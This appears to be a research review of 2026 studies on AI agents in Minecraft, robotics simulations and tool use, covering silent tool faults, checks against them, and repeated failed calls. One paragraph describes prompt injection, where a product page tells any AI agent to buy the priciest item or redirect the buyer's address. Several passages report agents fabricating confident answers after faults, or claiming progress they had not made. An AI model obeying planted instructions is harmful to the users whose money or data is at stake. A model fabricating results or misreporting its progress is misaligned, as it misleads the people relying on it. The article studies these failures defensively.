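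Checking an action can be just as awkward. If the agent holds down the forward key for two seconds and the next picture shows the same grey wall, the player could be pressed against the wall or still walking towards a large, featureless one. Coordinates would show whether the player had moved, but the picture alone doesn't.

### Hidden steps in MineExplorer

*MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that played Minecraft from screen images. Each task lasts at most three minutes of game time, or 1,800 steps, and the agent can look back at up to 20 earlier frames.

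The researchers wanted to test exploration rather than knowledge of Minecraft. They started with 3,382 existing tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each one with a summary of the game's rules and removed those that depend on facts peculiar to Minecraft, such as recipes nobody would guess, which left 1,497. A group of language-model agents then combined these into longer tasks with *hidden prerequisites*, steps that the goal requires but the instruction doesn't mention. For example, the instruction may ask for a block without mentioning the tool needed to mine it. Walking to something already in view doesn't count as a hidden prerequisite. Human reviewers kept 813 of the 1,039 resulting tasks.

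Software scores progress by applying rules to the game's own data, so the score doesn't depend on reading the screen correctly. A rule can check whether the inventory holds enough of an item, whether the player is standing near a target and facing it, or how many objects remain in an area.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 77.7% of the single-step tasks and 23.9% of those with hidden prerequisites. The last column shows the expected completion rate if each step succeeded 77.7% of the time, independently of the others.

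| Steps in the task | Completed by Claude Opus 4.6 | Expected from independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 36.4% |

The real figures are far below the expected ones, so the extra steps are harder than the same steps set as separate tasks. Extra time would probably not have helped much. The tasks that Opus completed took it 73 steps on average, and most of those it hadn't solved early on it never solved. (Opus may have had a small advantage. It helped to build the tasks, and the human reviewers watched its attempts when they decided which tasks were reasonable.)

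Ju and colleagues conclude from higher perception scores that models perceive better than they reason. This evidence is weak because the scores don't measure perception directly. When the agent reaches a milestone, every ability the milestone requires gets credit, and when it fails, none does. Their manual review of failures is more useful. The most common problem was getting to the target, followed by gathering materials. Carrying out an action wrongly and pursuing the wrong goal each accounted for about a tenth of the failures.

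They also varied how many frames Opus could see. It completed 23.0% of all tasks with one frame, 40.8% with ten, 41.1% with 20 and 37.6% with 50. The researchers suspect that the rate fell at 50 because old frames mislead the agent about the present. If the harness stores one frame per step, 20 frames cover only two seconds of play, so the improvement over one frame may come more from seeing motion than from remembering places.

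### Finding the way in Mine Odyssey

Newer models are much better at getting around. *MINE ODYSSEY* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in October on Minecraft copies of 30 real places, including Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace. Each of the 180 tasks lists two to 12 stops to visit in order. The agent has to find entrances, open doors and climb stairs, but it doesn't have to gather or craft anything.

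Its interface combines images and text. The agent gets screenshots, including the game's map if the agent opens it, and controls the player with short programs. The programs return data, a status or an error message, but the harness hides the exact coordinates of the stops. The game keeps running while the model generates a response. Separate software checks once a second whether the player is within 3.5 blocks of the next stop and on the right floor.

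GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, and Opus 5 completed 50.6%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.9%. Every model did worse indoors, where Astra scored 81.8% and Opus 5.5 scored 63.6%.

These scores can't be compared with those from MineExplorer because the two benchmarks have no model in common and differ in both what the agent receives and what it has to do. Mine Odyssey shows that the best current models can usually follow a route through a complicated building from screenshots. It doesn't show how well they would notice that they need a tool nobody has mentioned.

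A screen agent also has to choose where to look. In a copy of Hagia Sophia, Astra and Opus 5 entered the same passage and both saw a closed door ahead. Astra turned on the spot, found a staircase to its right and went up. Opus 5 walked to the door and then left, although the opening to the stairs was visible in its screen image. In the White House, DeepSeek spent 142.7 minutes revisiting the rooms around a blocked passage until it ran out of steps. Astra started from the same doorway and got past the blockage in 2.4 minutes.

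Cao and colleagues then changed what the screen showed. Showing the player's position and direction, a small local map and markers for distant stops together raised DeepSeek's success rate by 6.1 points. Drawing the correct route on the ground as a green trail lowered it by 2.8 points. That drop is only five tasks and could be chance, but it is surprising that the trail didn't help. Apparently an agent can have the right answer on the screen and still fail to act on it, much as ReImagin's agents misread some correct drawings.

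### Buildings made of valid blocks

Construction needs a check on the whole structure as well as on each part. Minecraft allows almost any block next to another, and most blocks stay in place even if the player removes everything beneath them. A program can therefore place 200 blocks without an error and leave a roof hanging in the air.

Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026), in *MineCEraft*, tested this with 723 building instructions that an expert in civil engineering helped to write. (This Lee is not the lead author of XENON.) The agent works through Mineflayer and receives text but no pictures. Software then checks three things about the building:

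- *Accuracy* covers the material, shape and size.
- *Safety* requires a chain of touching blocks from every block to the ground. A simulation also estimates the stress in the structure and compares its maximum, σ_max, with that of a good human design, σ_ref. The score is min(1, σ_ref/σ_max).
- *Planning* covers the order of work, such as columns before the roof, and how far the builder has to move between blocks.

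In one example, the task was to build a flat roof on exactly five columns, placed to make the roof as stable as possible. The model put the centre column against another one, so part of the roof had too little support. The maximum stress was about 140 megapascals, compared with 60 for an even layout, so the model's roof had a stability score of 0.43. Every block was in a legal position, and Minecraft reported no errors.

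The best model, GPT-5 mini, satisfied every pass-or-fail requirement in 39.6% of the problems. It used the right materials in 90.1% of the problems that specified them, but got the shape right in only 37.8%. One would expect this if models handle each block well but lose track of the whole structure. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering solved about 90% of a 25-task sample.

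The people did worse than the models on one kind of problem. When asked for the largest possible cabin from 56 planks, models often worked out that a hollow cube uses exactly 4³ − 2³ = 56 blocks, but neither person did. The models tested are fairly old, and the lack of pictures may have lowered their performance.

### Experiments inside the game

An agent can also experiment in a world to learn how it works. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciCrafter, a benchmark based on Minecraft's redstone wiring. The agent must build a circuit that lights 4 to 64 lamps when someone presses a button, either all at once or in a given pattern. This interface is also text only. The agent can query blocks, read a list of events and press the button up to 50 times per task. After each press, it receives the changes in the world but isn't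 told whether the circuit is correct, so it has to interpret the changes itself.

A few rules make large redstone circuits difficult to build. A signal starts at strength 15 and loses one with every block of wire, so a lamp too far away stays dark. A repeater restores the signal, but it works in only one direction and adds a delay, which matters if all the lamps must light together. In one failed attempt at 32 lamps, the agent placed repeaters backwards and 24 lamps stayed dark.

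The researchers added help in stages to find where agents went wrong. The figures are for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the eight models.

| Help given | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Hints about what to investigate | 52.5% |
| Hints and a second agent that runs controlled experiments | 64.0% |

By this measure, agents lost 26.5 points by not asking the right question and 11.5 through poor experiments. The first figure is probably too high because some hints came close to the answer, such as "Repeater-Signal-Regeneration" for 64 lamps. Zhou and colleagues add that a hint may help simply by prompting the agent to explore.

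The second agent repeated each experiment three times, kept controls and recorded its findings in a fixed format: a claim, its evidence, its limits and an example. When it summarised its findings freely instead, the success rate was 58.0%, so about half of the agent's benefit came from better notes. No test isolated mistakes in reading a result. The remaining 36 points cover everything else, including spatial reasoning and writing the code, and no model lit 64 lamps even with all the help.

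Misread results are easier to see in BuilderBench, a simulation in which a robot arm stacks cubes. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach gave Claude Opus 4.6 three attempts at each task. The model received exact coordinates as text and its own notes from earlier attempts. One task was to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies exactly over the edge of the lower cube, and the upper cubes fall. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees fixes this, because its corners then reach 2.8 cm from the middle, past the centres of the upper cubes at 2 cm.

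Opus noted that its first cube had slid to the ground and that the overlap was marginal. But it attributed the slide to the gripper nudging the cube, and planned to place the cubes in the same positions again. In another task, the solution was to hold both cubes at targets in mid-air. Opus guessed that an invisible platform would support them, although its cubes had already ended up on the ground in the first attempt. The coordinates were correct both times. Ghugare and colleagues observe that the agent nearly always tried what it expected to work and hardly ever ran a test just to learn something.

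### From one game to another

Robots will end up in places their developers never saw, so it matters whether their skills transfer. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a small Gemini model to play 3D games as a person does. The model receives only the video, without coordinates or inventory lists, and acts through key presses and mouse movements.

Without training on games, the same small Gemini model completed 3.2% of the team's tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. After training, SIMA 2 came close to the success rate of experienced human players in the games it had practised.

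The team then tested it in two games it had never played. In Minecraft, it succeeded in 26 of 50 types of task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie, compared with two for its predecessor. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, it beat its predecessor by more than 10 points. The tests were hard for people too. Those new to the games completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA ones on their first attempts. Some of the transfer to Minecraft must come from Gemini's existing knowledge of the game, which appears all over the internet. ASKA is a better test of transfer to an unfamiliar game because it only came out in 2024.

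SIMA 2 also walked to named landmarks in realistic scenes from Genie 3, a world model that generates a place as the player moves through it. The team sees this as a hint that such training could carry over to physical robots. It did not test any robots, and it gives examples of the Genie 3 results but no success rates.

### Language models in control of robots

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested the step to machines more directly in *Claude plays robotics*, work for Anthropic published in July. They connected 12 language models to simulations of the four-legged Unitree Go2, the humanoid Unitree G1, a Franka Panda arm in a kitchen, and simple devices such as a pendulum. They also used a physical Go2.

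The models controlled these bodies at several levels. A model could choose every movement itself, write a Python program or train a neural network to do so, or give instructions to a network that was already trained.

| What the model did | Simulated body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the motor forces at every step | Go2 | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
| Moved the gripper step by step | Arm | The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
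| Wrote a Python controller | Go2 | Several models balanced it for nearly two seconds |
| Set motor forces or wrote a controller | G1 humanoid | No model made it stand up |
| Steered a trained walking network | Go2 | Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on 11 navigation tasks |

The rows measure different things, so their figures aren't comparable, but the models got much further when another network controlled the joints. On the arm, the researchers paired each model with MolmoAct, a network that turns a camera image and an instruction into movements. The language model could accept, edit or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. Every model then did far better than it had alone, but worse than MolmoAct without supervision. Mythos Preview fell further below MolmoAct's unsupervised results than two older Claude models did, because it overruled MolmoAct too often. On three new tasks, where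 MolmoAct alone never succeeded, Mythos Preview's corrections led to success in a good share of attempts.

As in Mine Odyssey, models benefited from being told where they were. On the arm, the most useful aid was a cursor that the model could move over the camera image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. The cursor raised Mythos Preview's success on ten kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. For walking, a compass reading in degrees helped every model. Colouring the picture by depth made little difference, although a depth-coloured picture contains far more information than a compass reading.

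When the researchers replaced the camera images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1, older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so the newer models were getting details from the images that the text left out. All these figures predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and may already be out of date. On Mine Odyssey, Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher than Opus 5.

### What the simulator leaves out

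Berman and colleagues had the physical Go2 walk around an office. They ran too few trials to give success rates, but the failures show problems that a simulated score might not reflect.

*Delay* makes the largest measured difference. For the tests of balance, the researchers paused the simulator while the model chose its next action. A real Go2 would need about 83 decisions per second, roughly 200 to 400 times the 0.2 to 0.4 that the models made. A Minecraft player can usually stand still safely while the model chooses an action, but a robot without a balance controller falls over. Delay matters less for an arm fixed to a table, and the researchers didn't pause the simulator in those tests.

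*Sensor noise* includes ambiguous images, even when the camera is working properly. In one trial, the robot started with its back to a table marked with a large blue X and had to find the table. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table's reflection in a glass door and charged at the door until somebody stopped the robot. Depth was also less certain in the office, because another vision model had to estimate it from the camera image. In a corridor with plants and a water cooler, Opus 4.6 ignored the depth colours and turned towards the obstacles.

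*Friction* causes errors in movement. Simulators only approximate it, and a real robot's foot may slip on one floor and grip on another, so a command to turn 90 degrees may turn the robot by only 80. None of the tests isolates this effect. The closest is a simulated task in which a turn falls short and the model has to notice this from the next picture. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher on it than Opus 4.6, so models are getting better at correcting such errors. In the real office, however, no model completed a loop of the corridors. Some turned too far or not far enough, became disoriented and walked back the way they had come.

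Damage limits how often an agent can try again with a physical robot. The simulator put the robot back on its feet after every failed attempt to balance, and only a few models balanced it well the first time. In the pendulum task and a pinball game, most newer Claude models started no better than older ones but did better on later attempts. A physical robot might break during the early attempts. In one office trial, Opus 4.6 recognised a small trash can but judged it was out of the way because it appeared to the left of a crosshair on the picture. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot.

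The physical world also provides no automatic check on whether a robot has succeeded. In the search for the blue X, models often stopped more than a metre short, and some older ones walked past the table while reporting that they were getting closer. A simulator tracks the positions of both the robot and its target, so it can detect this mistake immediately, but in the office the researchers had to watch the robot to catch it.

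## Tools that return a wrong result without an error

An agent that gets text from its tools doesn't have to interpret a camera image, but the text can be wrong too. Suppose a user asks an agent to order 40 keyboards from the cheaper of two suppliers. The agent has already found that supplier A charges €38. Supplier B charges €45, and the agent now calls B's price lookup. In one version of the story, the lookup times out:

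`Error: request timed out after 30 seconds`

In another, it returns a price:

`{"item": "keyboard", "price": 31.50, "currency": "EUR"}`

After the timeout, the agent has no price to compare, so it can't continue with its plan. It will probably call the lookup again or search for the price elsewhere. When the lookup returns the wrong price, the agent goes ahead and orders from B because €31.50 is less than €38, and the user pays €280 too much.

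A *silent fault* is a tool result that is wrong but well formed and comes with no error message. For example, an image generator may return a picture that doesn't match the prompt. A silent fault resembles a test that passes when it should fail.

A working lookup doesn't produce timeout messages, so the message alone shows that something failed. But if the agent has no idea what B charges, a working lookup seems about as likely to return €31.50 as a faulty one. If one lookup in 100 is faulty, the chance of a fault is still about 1% after the agent has read the price. A price of €3.15 would be more suspicious. If a faulty lookup were 20 times as likely as a working one to return it, the chance of a fault would rise to 17%. To notice a silent fault, the agent needs an expectation to compare the result with.

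An incomplete result can be as harmful as a wrong one. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, counts a call as a silent failure if it appears to succeed, its result is not good enough for the task, and nothing discloses the shortfall. A search that returns only the first 100 of 3,000 records is harmless if the agent knows about the limit, but an agent that doesn't know may make the serious error of reporting that only 100 records exist.

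### What agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared explicit errors with silent faults in 1,920 trials. The 24 tasks each take several steps and use simulated services, such as a file system, a travel booking site and a trading account. A fifth of the trials ran normally. In the rest, software between the agent and its tools was ready to inject one of four faults, once per trial:

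- a timeout
- a missing tool, which the software reports as unavailable
- a renamed parameter, which makes the software reject the call
- a silent fault, which changes the content of a result, for example by moving a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list

Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the agent never made a call that would trigger the fault. For the rest, a language model read the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there had been a fault.

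| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Silent fault | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a silent fault. The rate for explicit errors varied little with the type of error. Timeouts and silent faults typically occurred at the same point in a run, so timing doesn't explain the difference between their rates.

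The first row is needed to interpret the others. On its own, 58.8% suggests that agents notice most wrong values. But in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked, the judge also found that the agent had treated the result as a problem, so some agents would have complained about a correct value too. If such complaints are equally common with and without a fault, and d is the probability that the fault itself causes a reaction, then

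0.588 = 0.268 + 0.732d

which gives d ≈ 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. By this estimate, agents noticed fewer than half of the wrong values. (It is only a rough estimate, because in the normal trials the judge read a call from the middle of the run, and most faults came earlier.)

Because agents also complain about correct results, a complaint is weak evidence that a result is wrong. If one result in 50 were wrong, only about 4% of complaints would be about wrong results.

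Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and silent faults lowered this rate by no more than chance could explain. But this comparison can miss errors, because Kraishan changed only the value that the agent read and compared only the state of the simulated services. Telling the user a wrong price doesn't change that state, so a run with this error can still count as recovered.

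### Reasoning models and reminders to check

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a model from the same family without extended reasoning. Across 450 matched pairs of trials with faults, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model think of another action more than it helps the model check a value.

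The judging method could explain part of this. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so a model that spotted a problem and worked around it without comment counted as not noticing, which would lower the first figure and raise the second. Changing the next action also isn't always an improvement, since the best response to a brief timeout is often to repeat the call. The comparison pools all four faults, so it doesn't show that reasoning models are worse at spotting wrong values in particular. The Qwen pair had the largest differences. One of the DeepSeek models often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

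Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. This didn't help. They treated silent faults as a problem in 60.6% of trials without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

With only 24 tasks, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for silent faults runs from 45.7% to 71.2%. The judge agreed with a human on 85.9% of 92 trials, with a kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which is decent but leaves room for error. The models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are also well behind current models.

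### Other studies that break tools on purpose

A warning did help in an older experiment. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models a calculator that returned wrong answers, with a digit replaced, the sign flipped or the number made much larger or smaller. They measured how often the models still answered correctly, and whether the models could tell right outputs from wrong ones when asked to accept or reject them. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, it got 46% of the problems right with the broken calculator. Adding a short disclaimer that told the model the tool could be wrong and asked it to check the output raised this to 81%.

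Kraishan points out that these models had to judge one output on request, while an agent has to notice a fault in the middle of a longer task. A model can also work out simple arithmetic for itself, which it can't do with a supplier's price. Sun and colleagues found that even with arithmetic, models rejected a wrong answer more readily when more of its characters were wrong, and the size of the numerical error mattered much less. A model may therefore accept an answer with one wrong leading digit, although that digit can change a total by thousands.

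In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks. Each tool fault is either explicit or silent, and either affects one call or persists. The main measure is how often an agent responds validly, by retrying, switching to another tool or stopping when the task has become impossible. With a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover, agents recovered from 81% of the explicit faults that affected one call, but only 28% of the silent ones. When faults persisted, they recovered from 38% of the explicit ones and 18% of the silent ones.

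That prompt's effect varied widely between models. When a silent fault affected one call, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task success from 6.75% to 43.25%, while MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%. Some of ToolMaze's silent faults are impossible values, such as a negative number of items in stock. A capable model told to look for faults can recognise these without having the right answer, so the result doesn't conflict with Kraishan's. Size alone did little to improve recovery from faults. Among the open-weight models, one with ten times as many parameters completed about 18 points more of the ordinary tasks but recovered from only about 5 points more of the faults.

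*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected timeouts, rate limits, truncated responses, changed data formats and stale data into four simulated services, and checked whether each task ended in the right state. A ReAct agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered, but this count covers only explicit errors, so truncated responses could make a task fail without being counted as faults.

Training can make agents much better at handling explicit errors. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than 50,000 example runs, most of which included a failure and a recovery from it. It reports that Gemma-3-12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86% (89.68% in its results table). GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the outcomes.

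These were mainly execution errors, such as timeouts, refused logins and malformed data, which come with an error message or break the program that reads the output. PALADIN also looks up each error in a catalogue of about 55 failures and follows the recovery listed for the closest match. Without the catalogue, Gemma's recovery rate fell to 61.4%. A wrong price of €31.50 comes with no error message to look up, so the high recovery rate is weak evidence of how well PALADIN handles silent faults.

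Averaging or ranking the recovery rates from these studies would be a mistake, because the studies count recovery differently. Suppose an agent accepts the price of €31.50 and reports it to the user without ordering anything. Kraishan's measure could count this as a recovery, because the supplier's system is in the right state. Zhu and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the agent did not retry, switch tools or stop. Gupta would leave it out of the recovery rate, because there was no error message.

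### What each check can catch

The agent or its harness can test a result before relying on it. The table applies four common checks to the keyboard order.

| Check | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range and units | A negative price, or 4,500 because the supplier lists prices in cents | €31.50, which is a normal price for a keyboard |
| A second, independent source | €31.50, if the other source gives €45 | A mistake that both sources copied from the same place |
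| Reading the state back after writing it | An order for 40 keyboards that the supplier's system saved as 4 | A wrong price that the agent itself copied into the order |
| A query with a known answer | A lookup that returns every price in the wrong currency | A fault that affects only this keyboard |

A few queries with known answers can miss a fault that affects a small share of items. Ten such queries have a 65% chance of revealing a fault that affects one item in ten, but only a 10% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred.

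Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) provide the best measurements of such checks in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data from another), and 11 of the APIs returned a wrong or incomplete result without an error. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

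For their main test, Dip and colleagues built a catalogue of 400 records and asked agents how many records matched two or three conditions. The catalogue's faults repeated on every call.

Range checks did badly there because a wrong count usually looks the same as a correct one. The researchers used a method from *Outcome Monitors* (2026) that learns rules from correct responses, such as what type a value should have and whether it should be positive. The rules flagged 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of the runs without one.

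Repeating a call does not replace checking a second source. When the harness repeated every call, 74.4% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% when it didn't. Repetition helped with ToolMaze's one-call faults, but the harness also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

None of these studies tested a fully independent source. In the closest test, the harness recounted the records by another route through the same API. This method returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified on fault types that the researchers hadn't designed it for. Dip and colleagues list reading data back after writing it as a possible check but didn't test it, and the studies above report no tests of known-answer queries. A related check, which changes a filter's value and tests whether the result changes, caught 26 of 28 filter names that the real APIs had ignored.

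Their main check uses a rule that correct counts must obey:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a catalogue has 120 liver samples, 30 of them from women. An agent asks for liver samples from women, but the API ignores the condition on sex and returns all 120. The harness then asks for liver samples that are not from women, and for all liver samples, and gets 120 both times. The first two counts should add up to the third, and they don't, so the API can't have answered all three queries correctly. The correct counts are 30, 90 and 120.

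A wrong count can still satisfy the rule if the fault affects all three queries consistently. In a separate test with new faults, one API also matched words with the same stem as the search term. The check didn't flag any of the 36 tasks, although 32 of the answers were wrong.

### Who acts on a failed check

The harness can check a tool's result before the model relies on it, and checking that early probably matters. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident, made-up answer. This happened when the agent accepted faulty data on first seeing it, before any retry.

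Dip and colleagues tried several responses to a failed count check. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers when there was a fault. The first column is the average for seven open-weight models, and the others are for three versions of GPT-5.6.

| What the harness did | Open models | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warned the model | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
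| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| Withheld the result and accepted only checked counts | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Silent faults still mislead models much newer than Kraishan's, and a correct warning often doesn't prevent the error. The open models reported the suspect count anyway in 64.4% of the runs where they got a warning. Their stated confidence fell and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so they hadn't simply overlooked it.

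Many models seem to assume that they have to give a number. The open models were wrong much less often when they were told they could say the count was unknown, though individual models still ranged from 0% to 59% wrong. This permission made almost no difference when there was no evidence of a fault. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found something similar when a tool failed without signalling it. Agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Adding one sentence to the prompt, naming a failure state that the agent could report, cut this roughly tenfold.

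Withholding the result was much more reliable, and it didn't lower the open models' accuracy when there was no fault. But it mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. The open models' share of correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because an agent can't recover a number that the API doesn't provide.

A simpler check did lead to correct answers on nine real APIs. The researchers gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, and 89.8% of their answers were wrong. When the harness rejected any request with a parameter name that wasn't on the API's published list, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%. The check turned a silent fault into an explicit error, which agents handle much better. It only catches mistakes in parameter names. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for a valid parameter, every answer was wrong.

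### Instructions planted in tool output

A tool result can also contain instructions planted by a third party. A seller could add a line to a product page telling any AI agent to buy the most expensive keyboard, or to send the buyer's address elsewhere. The harness puts this line into the same context as the user's request, so the agent may follow it. Checking the price doesn't help, because the price may be correct. Code outside the model can limit the damage by restricting which actions the agent may take.

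## Why agents repeat actions that have just failed

An agent can get a clear and correct error message and still make the same call again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gives an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Its task was to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer in a file. It converted the distance correctly and then made this call:

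`write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`

The call failed, apparently because the simulated workspace accepts only plain values as arguments, not expressions like `str(54.6806)`. The harness added the call and the error message to the context. The model then wrote exactly the same call four more times, until it ran out of steps.

Larger models do this too. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical tool call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two sets of questions when it chose one step at a time. It often did so right after the call had failed or returned nothing. Planning ahead cut the rates to 1.9% and 5.9%. (Unlike a call that timed out, a call with a bad argument will fail every time.)

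An agent may repeat a failed action because the model misreads the error message, in which case a clearer message or a better model should help. It may also do so because language models tend to repeat text already in their context. The harness records the failed call there, which makes the model more likely to write it again, regardless of the error message. In that case, developers should change what the harness records.

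### Corrective gain

Gumaan found a way to measure how much each explanation contributes. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the action that fails, o the error message, and π the probability that the model writes exactly that action next. The *corrective gain* is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

G is positive when recording the failure made the action less likely, as it should, and negative when it made the action more likely. The logarithms are natural, so G is in nats, and a G of −1 means that the action's probability grew by a factor of about 2.7.

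To separate the two explanations, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral observation n, such as "Call recorded", which doesn't reveal whether the call worked. The loss then splits into two parts:

copying = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

meaning = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, n)

The contributions from copying and from meaning add up to −G. If a model understood the error and acted on it, the contribution from meaning would be strongly negative. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying contributed 9.91 nats and meaning contributed 4.00, so G was −13.91.

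The experiment covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Corrective gain on tool calls was negative for all six and averaged −17.38 nats, or about one nat per token of the call. Copying accounted for 83% of this. The error message also made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again.

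A more intuitive measure compares four possible calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose the most likely token, they produced that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The three SmolLM2 models produced it in 27% to 43% of cases after the failure, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

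Three of the models also tried to repair Python programs using real error messages. This time the messages pushed the models slightly away from the failed program, so the models could evidently read them to some extent, but the tendency to copy was still much stronger.

Repetition stayed about as likely whether Gumaan cut the error message to the error's name or added a hint naming the right argument. Quoting the failed call in the message made repetition more likely by 0.71 nats, and a second identical failure added 3.33 nats. Python's error reports include the faulty line by default, so a coding agent often sees that line twice.

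Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, for example by dropping an argument, so that every model faced the same mistakes. The models would rarely have made these calls themselves, which is why the probabilities started so low. But an agent stuck in a loop chose its failed call itself, so the call was already likely before the harness recorded it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent would repeat its own mistakes less often if the harness kept no record of them.

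### Four remedies

In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions on 24 simulated office tasks, with up to six steps per task. It always generated the most likely next token. The table compares ways of handling a failed call.

| What the harness did | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
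| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Used the description and the block together | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed attempt (a *clean restart*) | 80% | 67% | 33% |

*Describing the failure* means recording what went wrong without quoting the call, for example that `create_event` failed because an argument was badly formatted. In the first experiment, this removed 76% of the unwanted effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the call.

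*Blocking the string* stops the model from writing the last token of a call that has already failed. In the file-writing task, this prevented exact repetition, but the model kept making the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument, and it never solved the task. XENON, the Minecraft agent, similarly removes actions from the model's list once they have failed too often.

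The instruction not to repeat had no statistically clear effect on repetition, yet the model solved 14 tasks with it and 10 without. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. The remedies that reduced repetition most did not raise the success rate, partly because such a small model has other problems. In 18% of its actions, for example, it wrote prose where the harness expected a call.

*The clean restart* did worst because deleting the failure restores the exact context that led to it, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write the same call again. The first failure in a run can't count as a repeat, so five identical failures in a row give a repeat rate of 80%, and six give 83%. The measured 80% is therefore about as high as the rate can go.

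This result also changes how we should read the first experiment. When the mistakes were the agent's own, it repeated itself far less often with the standard record (31%) than with no record (80%). Copying makes the error message less useful, but this agent was still better off with the record.

### When clearing the context helps

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the context before every retry. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and later attempts, made with the failure still in the context, succeed with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is

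1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

A clean restart replaces p₁ with p₀. It always helps in this model, because Yang assumes that p₁ is lower.

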